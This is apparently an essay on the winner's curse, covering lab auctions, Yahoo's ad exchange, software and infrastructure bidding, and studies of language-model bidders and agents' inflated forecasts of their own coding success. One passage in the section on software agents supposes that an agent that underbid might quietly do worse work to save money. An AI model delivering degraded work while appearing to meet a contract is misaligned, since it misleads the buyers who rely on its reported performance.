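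Agents that correct for the winner's curse can still lose work to agents that don't. If every bidder adds the same amount to its bid, the same agent wins as before and only the price changes. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes this point about profit margins, using simulated auctions in which 112 language models compete to answer queries. In those auctions, low winning bids do no harm by themselves, and queries go to the wrong model only when bidders shade their bids by different amounts. In a task auction with a common cost, an agent that makes no correction underbids those that do, so it wins the work and loses money on it.

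Bidders in existing agent markets may not correct for what winning reveals. In Gemp and colleagues' market, they bid below their valuations only to leave room for profit, because the model treats valuations as private. Yet an agent's valuation is the price it expects for the partly finished task, minus its own running costs. That resale price probably depends on the task's difficulty as well as the agent, so part of it may be common to all bidders.

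### When winning is good news

Winning is bad news when bidders want the same thing or are good at the same tasks. Chen, Nguyen and Shum (2026), in *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, analyse the opposite case. In their model, an object is in one of two hidden states. Each of two bidders can use it in only one state and receives a private signal about which state it is in. If the bidders need opposite states, winning suggests that the rival's signal pointed away from the state the rival needs, and therefore towards the one the winner needs.

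Whether winning lowers or raises a bidder's estimate of the object's value depends on how likely the two bidders are to need the same state. Suppose a bidder with a neutral signal values the object at 0.50 before the auction, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rival always needs the same state, winning lowers that value to 0.375. If the rival needs the same state only 10% of the time, winning raises it to 0.60. At a probability of one half, winning leaves the value unchanged. These results come from a specific two-bidder model, but the reasoning applies to specialised agents. If it is unclear whether a bug is in the database or the interface, a database specialist that outbids an interface specialist has some reason to think the bug is in the database.

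The number of rivals also matters, and an agent in an open marketplace may not know it. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, show that when this number is unknown, what a bidder should conclude from winning no longer moves in one direction as its bid rises. They find a "winner's blessing" at low bids, which win mainly when few others have bid. The equivalent in a task auction is a high-priced offer that wins because almost nobody else replied.

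### People in laboratory auctions

To avoid the curse, a bidder has to imagine having won and then revise its estimate, and most people in experiments don't do this. Thaler describes how Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students at Boston University. The students underestimated the value on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13, but the winning bids in the 48 auctions averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

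A follow-up experiment removed the rival bidders. The participant offers to buy a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 per share. The owner knows this value and accepts any offer that at least matches it. The company is worth 50% more to the participant than to the owner. If the owner accepts $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average, so it is worth an average of $45 to the participant. Every positive offer loses money on average, yet more than 90% of participants made one, and most offered between $50 and $75. In a later version, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result of each, but only five learned to offer $1 or less.

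Kagel and Levin (1986) tested the common-value model. They drew a value at random, gave each participant a private estimate within a known distance of it, and ran first-price auctions. In small groups, bidders made 65% of the equilibrium profit. In groups of six or seven, they lost 88 cents per auction, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.68. Participants bid more aggressively in the larger groups, although the equilibrium strategy is to bid slightly more cautiously. A second-price version by Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1987) produced the same pattern.

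Of these experiments, the one by Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1987) is most like a task auction, because the lowest bidder won the sale. Bidders lost money in both small and large groups. Managers of construction firms, who submit such bids for a living, did no better than students. The researchers suggest that the managers avoid the curse at work by using rules of thumb learned for particular situations, and that these rules didn't carry over to the laboratory. Similarly, an AI agent that bids sensibly on a familiar kind of task might still suffer the curse on an unfamiliar one.

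Avery and Kagel (1997) added a private part to the common value. Two bidders competed for an object worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and each saw only one of the numbers. One bidder also received an extra $1 for winning. In theory, the bidder with this small advantage wins every auction. The other bidder knows that it can win only when its rival's number is low, so it bids less, which makes winning even safer for the rival. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses the experiment and reports that the advantaged bidders won only 62–71% of the time. If both bidders had bid their own number plus the average of the other, along with any bonus, the advantaged bidder would have won 78% of the time, which is closer to the observed rate than the theoretical 100%. This naive bidding was more common among inexperienced bidders.

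### Uncertain values and uncertain probabilities

In these experiments, bidders were unsure what the prize was worth, but an agent in a task auction often knows the payment and is unsure of its chance of earning it. Ngangoué and Schotter tested whether this difference matters by having groups of four students bid for lotteries. In one version, a lottery might have a 60% chance of paying an unknown value between 30 and 90 credits. In the other, it might have an unknown chance between 30% and 90% of paying 60 credits. Each student received a signal of the unknown number that was off by at most 4 or 8 points.

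The two versions are strategically identical. A signal of 71 implies an expected payoff of 42.6 credits in both, since 60% of 71 equals 71% of 60. With an error limit of 4 points, a bidder who allows for what winning reveals breaks even at about 41.2 credits and bids about 40.2 in equilibrium. But the students bid an average of 13.6 credits more than the expected payoff when the value was uncertain, and close to the equilibrium on average when the probability was uncertain. Eissa, Rosmer and Yap's *A Comment on The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle (2023)* reproduced the analysis, checked the sample's construction, and confirmed the qualitative results.

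The difference seems to come from how the students valued the lotteries during an auction. When they priced the same lotteries outside an auction, the gap between the two versions mostly disappeared. After 40 auctions, they overestimated the average payoff of the uncertain-value lotteries but not that of the uncertain-probability ones. Ngangoué and Schotter suggest that a large prize may encourage wishful thinking more than a high probability does.

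Even with uncertain probabilities, people don't seem to understand what winning reveals. After the 40 auctions, the researchers asked students in both versions to estimate the payoff assuming their signal was the highest of the four. The students should have lowered their estimates, but they barely changed them. Winners still lost money, an average of 10.04 credits with uncertain probabilities and 24.04 with uncertain values. Even when the average bid is about right, the highest bid wins, and the winner may have bid too much for reasons unrelated to their signal.

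There is also reason to doubt that the better average bidding would carry over to bids stated as chances of success. The students received signals as percentages but had to bid in credits. Ngangoué and Schotter suspect that this conversion led the students to multiply the probability by the prize, and so to think about the average payoff. Earlier research found that people's answers are more prone to bias when the answers are on the same scale as the information. An agent that turns its forecast into a price, as on the NEAR marketplace, has to make a similar conversion, but an agent that bids "80%" does not. Ngangoué and Schotter propose testing the idea with bids made as a fraction of a dollar, which would put signal and bid on the same scale.

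The students also received accurate signals with a known maximum error. An AI agent must make its own forecast, which may be biased, and nobody tells it how far off the forecast could be. Competition inflated the students' estimates of values but not of probabilities, and there is no evidence that it affects language models' estimates in the same way.

### Language models as bidders

Language models show the winner's curse in common-value auctions too. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions in which every bidder was a copy of the same model. Each copy received the rules, a private signal and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. It wrote a short plan and then made one sealed bid, without feedback from earlier auctions. The table shows the results for winning GPT-4o bidders in auctions that sold to the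 highest bidder.

| Bidders | Winner's mean profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Winner's mean profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Losses grow with the number of bidders and are smaller under the second-price rule, as the theory predicts for bidders who don't correct enough for what winning reveals. But the design makes it hard to attribute all of the loss to that mistake. In the study's standard common-value setting, the true value lies between 20 and 29, and signals can be off by as much as 20. If the runs in the table used these numbers, a mean loss of 5.55 implies an average winning bid of about 30, which is more than the item could be worth. A bidder who knew the range and whose only mistake was ignoring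 what winning reveals would have bid 24.5 on most signals and lost far less. GPT-4o may therefore also have treated a very noisy signal as more accurate than it was.

Shah and colleagues also compared five models in auctions with three bidders. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew its own private value. In common-value auctions it made smaller errors than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama-3-8B, but they were still substantial, so its skill with private values evidently didn't give it the right correction for common ones. For every model except GPT-4o, the study had only about 30 usable common-value bids or rounds per auction format. The newest of the five models dates from August 2025, so the results may not describe today's leading systems.

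*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found a similar problem in ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both models bid somewhat below their valuations, but when those valuations were high, they still bid enough to suffer the winner's curse. When valuations were low, they responded too little to the possibility that they had underestimated the item. Feedback on past outcomes made the curse less severe. The human competitors were simulated, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to bidding against these models.

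The same study found that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to language models that bid aggressively. The equilibrium bid assumes that rivals also correct for the winner's curse. In a task auction against rivals that ask too little, a careful agent wins only when its own estimate is even lower, so winning gives it even more reason to doubt that estimate.

A bidder can also choose badly when it has nothing to estimate. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a known private value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with a chance of winning estimated from eBay closing prices and a simulated advertising market. The models had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between value and bid. This setup rules out the winner's curse because the value is certain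 and private.

With reasoning cut off at 768 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), wrong choices on the eBay menus cost the models 7–17% of the profit that an exact calculator would have earned. In many cases a model wrote down the expected profits, with the best bid ranked first, and then chose another bid. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause. When the models chose wrongly, they disproportionately picked the highest bid on the menu, the one most likely to win. For four of the six models, the highest bid made up 40–48% of wrong answers, compared with about 18% if they had picked wrong options at random.

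Much of the loss came from the token limit. When five of the models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, they recovered 91–100% of the calculator's advantage over a model that didn't reason. Under the tighter limit, software flagged answers that disagreed with the numbers in the model's own reasoning, and the calculator's bid replaced them. This raised the share recovered on the eBay menus from 42–85% to 84–100%.

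*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) likewise found that what a model says is a poor guide to whether its bidding has improved. In private-value auctions with models from four families, some changes to the instructions improved bids without increasing the language that the researchers associated with understanding the rules. Telling models to be risk-averse made them talk much more about risk but moved their bids $1.51 further from the correct amount.

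Khaleti and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on three products in each market, and they don't know whether larger models also tend to bid high. In a first-price task auction, the same tendency would mean asking too low a price in order to win. An agent could then lose money even with a perfect forecast, and it would lose more if it also ignored what winning reveals.

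## People and firms chosen on their own estimates

Choosing the most confident bidder would work well if people who are right put themselves forward and people who are wrong held back. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, using 2,153 online participants and almost 70,000 decisions.

### When confident people are right

Each participant worked through 15 reasoning problems that people often get wrong, such as forecasting compound growth or revising a probability in light of new evidence. After each problem, most participants decided how strongly to back their own answer. In the auction version, ten people each received 100 points and bid as many as they liked. The five highest bidders paid what they had bid, and each earned 100 points if their own answer was correct. Someone 70% sure of an answer could expect to earn 70 points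 by winning, and so had no reason to bid more. In two other versions, participants bet on their answers or cast votes for them in a committee of ten.

Participants solved 28% of the problems. In the auctions, people with a correct answer bid 56.4 points on average and people with a wrong one bid 43.6, so the winners were right more often than their groups as a whole. The benefit varied greatly between problems. On one that required several steps of strategic reasoning, the auction achieved 70% of the improvement that a perfect selector could have made. Another problem, which people get wrong because of the winner's curse, involved buying a company from an owner who knows its value. The figure there was −15%, worse than a random draw, because people who had fallen for the curse bid at least as much as people who had avoided it.

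These differences depended mostly on how closely confidence tracked performance. Enke and colleagues asked a separate group how likely their answers were to be correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.39, and it was negative for six of the 15 problems. The auction's improvement tended to be larger on problems where this correlation was higher (r = 0.69, or r = 0.90 when the same people stated their confidence and then bid).

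Average overconfidence mattered much less, although it was large. Participants gave their correct answers a 76% chance of being right and their wrong answers a 64% chance, which implies an average confidence of about 67%, but only 28% of their answers were right. Overconfidence that everyone shares doesn't change who wins, so the average bias drops out of the skill-and-bias formula.

The results give only a rough idea of how well a task auction would select bidders. The participants bid after answering, whereas a contractor bids before starting work. Half of the participants won, so the selection was mild. The correlations are between confidence and a single right or wrong answer, so they probably understate how well confidence tracks underlying ability.

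Enke and colleagues tentatively suggest that confidence is least informative when a problem has a misleading intuitive answer. On two such problems, about half of all responses were the same wrong answer, and confidence had almost no correlation with being right. On three problems where wrong answers were more varied, the correlation was positive. The pattern is based on only nine problems. Thirty-eight researchers, mostly behavioural or experimental economists, expected both the correlation and the auction's benefit to be larger than they were.

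### Yahoo's advertising exchange

Yahoo's Right Media Exchange auctioned ad space on web pages. Some advertisers paid each time their ad appeared, some only if a viewer clicked on it, and others only if the viewer then did something else, such as make a purchase. To compare these offers, the exchange multiplied each bid by its own estimate of how often viewers would respond. If an advertiser offers $1 per click and 1% of viewers click, showing the ad once is worth 1 cent.

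Marron writes in *Yahoo's Self-Inflicted Winner's Curse* that Yahoo was proud of its predictions but puzzled that the winning ads drew fewer clicks and sales than predicted. *Comparing predicted prices in auctions for online advertising* (Bax, Kuratti and colleagues, 2011) reports that, without any correction, the shortfall was about 20% for winning ads priced per action and less than 10% for those priced per click.

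The difference between the two figures fits the theory. If an ad has a true response rate of p and the exchange has shown it n times, the estimated rate is typically off by a fraction of about 0.8/√(np). An ad that gets a purchase from one viewer in a thousand has produced about ten purchases after 10,000 showings, so its estimate is typically off by 25%. An ad that gets a click from one viewer in a hundred has produced about 100 clicks, so its estimate is typically off by 8%. No estimate is needed when the advertiser pays for every showing. The exchange therefore tended to favour the ads with the least precise estimates, even if those estimates were unbiased.

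Yahoo was the seller, but it had the buyer's version of the problem, because its exchange made the forecasts, chose the highest one and earned less than it expected. An advertiser lost nothing when the exchange overestimated its ad, because it could know exactly what a click was worth to it and paid only for the clicks it received. In *The Design of Advertising Exchanges*, McAfee (2011) therefore treats the exchange's error as independent of the usual winner's curse, which arises through the bids. A task platform that predicts agents' performance with its own model, as IEMAS does, is in the same position as Yahoo.

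Bax and colleagues corrected the estimates by subtracting a multiple c of their standard error:

corrected rate = p − c·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the estimated rate. With c = 1 and 10,000 showings, this lowers an estimated purchase rate of 0.1% by about a third and an estimated click rate of 1% by a tenth. In simulated auctions with 30 ads competing for five spaces, tuning c for each space reduced the revenue lost to estimation errors from 6.2% to 4.9%. The correction also makes it harder for new ads to win, and the exchange can learn how good they are only by showing them.

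### Low bids for software projects

When a buyer hires a contractor, the bidder usually makes the estimate itself, so both of them can lose from its errors. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, studied how much extra work to expect when a client chooses a low estimate. If the firms' estimates are right on average, the expected overrun, as a share of the average estimate, is

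(1 − ρ·σ_actual/σ_estimated)·(1 − w),

where ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, the two σ's are their standard deviations, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average one. Suppose the average estimate for a job is 100 hours and the client picks a firm that estimates 50. If ρ is 0.6 and estimates vary twice as much as actual effort, only 30% of the firm's apparent 50-hour advantage is real. It should be expected to need 85 hours, which is 35 more than it planned.

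Jørgensen reports in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* that his group also tried the experiment with real firms. The group invited 35 companies to bid a fixed price for the same software and hired four to build it. The three it chose wholly or partly for their low price overran their cost estimates by 130–174%, while the one it chose mainly for competence overran by 15%. The cheapest firm delivered the worst software, and the lower the bid, the more work the client had to do to support and monitor the project.

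However, the fourth firm charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest, and a firm that overruns by 174% reaches only 2.7 times its estimate. If prices were roughly proportional to estimates, optimism explains only part of the price gap, and the cheapest firm may still have done the job for less.

Four firms are too few to show how often low bids go wrong. *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* (Jørgensen, 2013) draws on records of 785,326 small projects from vWorker, an online marketplace for programmers. It analyzes the 111,487 that cost at least $100 and attracted more than one bidder. Of these, 28% failed, meaning the client rated the work 3 or lower out of 10 or the project was cancelled after a dispute. This definition of failure is broader than contractor default.

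Among contractors with similar records, choosing a bid 25% below the average raised the odds of failure by 9%, or about 2 percentage points from a starting failure rate of 28%. The contractor's record mattered more. Choosing someone who had failed on 15% of past projects instead of 5% raised the odds by 33%, or about 6 points from the same starting rate. Clients who chose low bids also tended to choose contractors with slightly worse records.

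Jørgensen attributes the effect of price to contractors who bid too low and then do worse work to limit their loss. Part of the loss then falls on the client, who can't specify every aspect of quality beforehand. Alternatively, clients who look for low prices may be worse at managing projects. Accounting for each client's history of failed projects hardly changed the result, but the evidence is still only correlational.

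The two studies differ on whether a low bid indicates a weak contractor. Among the 35 firms, those with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than those without it. On vWorker, bid size did not correlate with the bidder's past ratings or failures. Clients there could learn almost nothing about a contractor's general ability from a low bid, though the bid may still have reflected an optimistic view of that job.

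### Construction executives

In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) describe the experiment in which the construction managers mentioned in Thaler's review suffered the winner's curse. The executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, bid to supply an item, and the lowest bid won. The cost was the same for every bidder, but none of them knew what it was. With four bidders, the winning executive lost an average of $1.01 per auction, compared with 37 cents for students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Equilibrium bidding would have earned both groups more than $5.

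The researchers then added two students to a group of five executives. The executives were right to bid higher against more rivals, but they raised their bids only slightly, which was not enough. When cost estimates could be off by up to $12, the average loss grew from 57 cents with four bidders to $1.98 with seven. When they could be off by up to $24, it grew from $2.77 to $3.22.

In 11 auctions with seven bidders, the researchers also announced the highest cost estimate that any bidder had received. The winning price rose by $2.91, although in equilibrium it should have fallen by $1.60, because better information leaves bidders with less profit. The bidders had apparently been trusting low estimates, and the announcement made them more cautious.

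Executives who bid like this at work would go bankrupt. Dyer and colleagues explain why they don't by pointing to rules of thumb learned on the job and to differences in private costs. Some firms are busier than others, so a low bid may come from a firm with idle workers rather than one that misjudged the job. A contractor can also recover some losses by renegotiating or by charging for changes. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* gives similar explanations: the industry has ways to escape bids that are too low, contractors learn how to evaluate jobs, and private costs differ. These protections are incomplete, since everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money.

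Dyer and colleagues expect the curse to be strongest in new markets, markets with high turnover, and markets where many bidders take part too rarely to learn from experience.

### Infrastructure: deception or selection

Governments choose which roads and railways to build before any contractor bids, and they rely on forecasts of cost and benefit, often from the projects' own promoters. Flyvbjerg argued in 2009 that the projects that look best on paper get built, and that these tend to be the ones whose costs are most underestimated and whose benefits are most overestimated. He blamed deliberate misrepresentation, reasoning that honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero.

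In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) reply that honest errors would be evenly spread across all proposals, but we learn the true costs only of the projects that get built. If decision-makers prefer projects with low cost estimates, the completed ones will overrun on average even when every forecaster is honest. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deception too, but argue that overruns alone can't prove it.

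They also reject Flyvbjerg's conclusion that such forecasts make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading. In their model, a stricter threshold for approval increases the disappointment but improves the chosen projects. Suppose the true values of proposed projects average $100 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the forecasts have independent errors with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. If a government builds every project with an above-average forecast, the forecasts for those projects average $122.6 million and their true values $111.3 million. If it builds only the 16% with the highest forecasts, the forecasts average $143.1 million and the true values $121.6 million, so the average shortfall rises from $11.3 million to $21.5 million.

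Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect of forecast errors on project selection using 461 Swedish road and rail proposals. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. As the errors grew, the average true ratio of the selected projects declined only slowly and stayed far above that of a random selection. But the simulated errors were unrelated to a project's quality. If promoters of weak projects exaggerate the most, choosing the projects with the best forecasts could be much less useful, or even harmful.

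Some governments add a standard percentage to every cost estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that this makes budgets more realistic but doesn't change which projects rank highest. Adjusting estimates improves the choice only if the government knows which kinds of project have more biased estimates and adjusts each kind separately.

### Other reasons for low bids and overruns

A low bid can be deliberate. A young firm may accept a loss to gain its first reference client, and a firm with little money may gamble on a difficult job because it can default if the job goes badly. Others bid low because they expect to charge for changes later. All these firms may have forecast their costs accurately, and those that charge for changes may make a profit while the buyer pays more than the contract price.

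The work can also change after the award. If a city adds a station to a rail line, the final cost will exceed the original estimate, even if that estimate was accurate for the line as first planned. Comparing final costs with early budgets therefore overstates how wrong the forecasts were.

Jørgensen's experiment is less open to these objections than most procurement data, because all the firms bid for the same software and their cost overruns are measured against each firm's own estimate. Yahoo's exchange is even less open to them, because the advertisers didn't supply the response forecasts and there was no contract to renegotiate. It provides the best evidence here that selection causes shortfalls outside the laboratory, though the reported figures don't rule out some general bias in Yahoo's predictions.

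### From firms to software agents

The reasoning about rankings applies to any bidder. If AI agents' forecasts barely track their results, an auction will choose little better than a random draw, and lowering every forecast by the same amount won't help. But we can't use the correlations that Enke and colleagues measured in people to estimate how closely a language model's confidence tracks its performance.

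Markets for AI agents also fit Dyer and colleagues' description of where the curse should be strongest, because they are new and developers replace models every few months. Construction executives learned from years of jobs that lost money, but an unprofitable bid doesn't affect a language model's later bids unless its operator records the result and feeds it back.

Agents may also lack some of the protections that keep contractors in business. When a program awards a task, runs a fixed set of tests and pays only if they pass, an agent that has bid too low can't renegotiate or charge for changes. It might still do worse work to save money, as Jørgensen suspects human contractors do, particularly if its operator limits spending on each task to what the price will cover. An owner could also have an agent bid low on purpose to build a track record.

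The cost estimate for a rejected railway can't be checked, because the railway is never built. With software agents, a buyer can investigate why winning forecasts are too high by giving copies of the same task to the agents that lost the auction. If forecasts are accurate on average across all the bidders and only the winners fall short, the cause is selection. If the losers also fall well short of their forecasts, the agents are overconfident in general.

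## How well AI agents predict their own success

Language models overestimate their chances of success even when no auction favors overconfident bidders. Three studies of coding and computer tasks, published between December 2025 and October 2026, found that every model tested succeeded less often than it forecast. In the two more recent studies, forecasts made before the attempt were 13 to 77 percentage points too high, depending on the model. These differences between models matter more to a buyer than the average error because they affect which agent wins.

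An agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, while it works or after it finishes. Only an estimate made before the work starts can inform a bid. An estimate made partway through can help an operator decide when to stop a failing attempt, and an estimate of finished work can help a buyer decide whether to accept it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied estimates made before and after answering a question. It trained models to predict whether they knew the answer, without reference to any particular answer, and asked them how likely their own proposed answers were to be true.

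### First impressions of a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In the first, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families read 1,140 Python tasks and stated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt told them not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after a positive prediction would be a very costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks separately, and each solved fewer than it had forecast.

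Most of the models gave somewhat higher forecasts to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. More capable models didn't reliably forecast better. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable, and the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones seemed to improve as well. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, though several were better at telling the two apart than most of the Claude models.

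The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment because a model that reasons first could solve a short task before forecasting its result. An agent that reasons before it bids might do better, although reasoning didn't help in the third experiment, which allowed it.

### Nine contracts, a dollar each way

In the second experiment, the models acted as contractors. Each received nine offers in a row to solve a Python task, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for an incorrect one. For every offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The model could see all earlier offers, decisions and results when it considered the next offer. The instructions explained that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

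Half of the offers were for tasks the model could do. To arrange this, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every offer or none would make no money on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

Only some models learned from failure. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth offer, the rate of a contractor with perfect foresight, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, and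 each still forecast an average success rate above 50% on the ninth contract.

The profits rose mainly because models declined more work. Most of them became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, and some of the smaller ones became worse. The arithmetic of the contracts shows how this can pay:

average profit per contract = $0.50 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

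A model can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if its forecasts don't improve. Suppose a model forecasts either 95% or 80% for every task, and it gives the higher number to 60% of the tasks it can do and 30% of the tasks it can't. Its average forecast is 87%, although it can do only half of the tasks. If it accepts every task it forecasts above 50%, it takes all the contracts and earns nothing. If it accepts only the tasks it forecasts at 95%, it takes 45% of the contracts and earns 15 cents per offer. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed in much the same way. Its acceptance rate fell a lot, its average forecast fell only somewhat, and its discrimination didn't improve.

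### Were the contractors rational?

The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the forecast cutoff that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these cutoffs accounted for nearly all of the decisions. The cutoffs were above 50%, the level at which a contractor that cares only about average profit would start accepting contracts. A model with an 80% cutoff treats a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one, because an 80% chance of gaining a dollar is just enough to make up for a 20% chance of losing one.

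Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide roughly rationally but that inflated forecasts spoil their decisions. Their test of rationality is fairly weak, because a model that accepts almost every contract passes it trivially, and any cutoff strictly between 0% and 100% is consistent with preferring more money to less. The instructions also told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so part of the apparent risk aversion may come from following instructions.

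In a task auction, a model that learns to decline work gets better at choosing when to bid, which protects its owner. But a buyer who ranks bids by their stated chance of success would still receive inflated estimates from it.

The contracts also included only tasks that all the models could do or that none could, so a model could do well just by recognizing tasks that are hard for everyone. That would help a buyer decide whether to award a task, but it wouldn't help with choosing between agents, which is what a buyer most needs from competing bids. The choice of agent could have made a difference on the other 676 of the original 1,140 tasks, where some models succeeded and others failed.

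### Forecasts after reading the code

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict their own success on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Before each attempt, a second copy of the same model searched and read the existing code, which it could not change or run, and estimated the chance that the working copy would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

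A bidder that inspects a job before setting its price is in a similar position, but the inspection didn't produce realistic forecasts. On average, GPT forecast a 70% chance of success, Claude 64% and Gemini 99%. Gemini's forecasts were so close to 100% that they hardly distinguished harder tasks from easier ones, and its AUROC was 0.53.

GPT scored 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and Claude scored 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78). The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks, so the forecasts might be fairly useful for sorting tasks or no better than chance.

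A buyer who knew each model's true success rate would have predicted its results better from that rate than from its forecasts. Using the success rate as the forecast for every task would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.20 for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini. The actual forecasts scored 0.33, 0.34 and 0.77. Most of the difference arises because the average forecast differed from the success rate, so the forecasts could still help show which tasks a model is more likely to complete.

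The three models' forecasts all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. A buyer can't detect this kind of shared error by comparing bids.

### Confidence while the work is under way

Estimates might improve once an agent has started and knows what the task involves. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported bug in existing software. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each task. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. In the prompt, the researchers told the models they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on success at the task.

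Most models' estimates of their own success did not improve as they worked, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better between successes and failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early on because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but the improvement disappeared as their confidence gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

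In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence moved the other way. A separate copy of the model assessed the unfinished work at three points and became more doubtful each time. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, 10 points below its true success rate. This growing doubt did little to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and Claude lost slightly more confidence on the attempts that succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though it stayed very overconfident. The two studies may disagree because the estimates in the other study came from the agent doing the work, while those in this one came from an observer whose instructions mentioned signs of confusion.

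Agents' confidence may become a useful signal only late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares agents' confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the work. Confidence rose by 15 points on correct attempts and fell by 6 points on incorrect ones, and the two groups diverged in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's explanation is that agents keep switching between approaches, so their early confidence refers to plans they later abandon. If so, forecasting success for a bid is even harder, since the agent may not yet have tried any of the approaches it will end up using.

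### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also had a copy of each model review the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). They either asked the reviewer whether the patch was correct or told it to look for bugs first. The table compares both kinds of review with the forecasts made beforehand.

| Model | Overconfidence before | After, standard review | After, looking for bugs | AUROC before | After, standard review | After, looking for bugs |
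|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Seeing the patch didn't help the standard reviewers tell success from failure. All three models told them apart slightly better before the attempt, although none of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because it required knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

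Prompting the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, but a prompt can do that by lowering every estimate without adding information. For GPT, estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt merely shifted them all down. A simple statistical recalibration of the standard reviews produced much better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30.

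The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for working ones. Claude's fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This suggests the search for bugs turned up real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). The bug-finding review also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task instead of 23. The researchers tried it only on finished patches, so it may not work for a bidder that has no patch yet.

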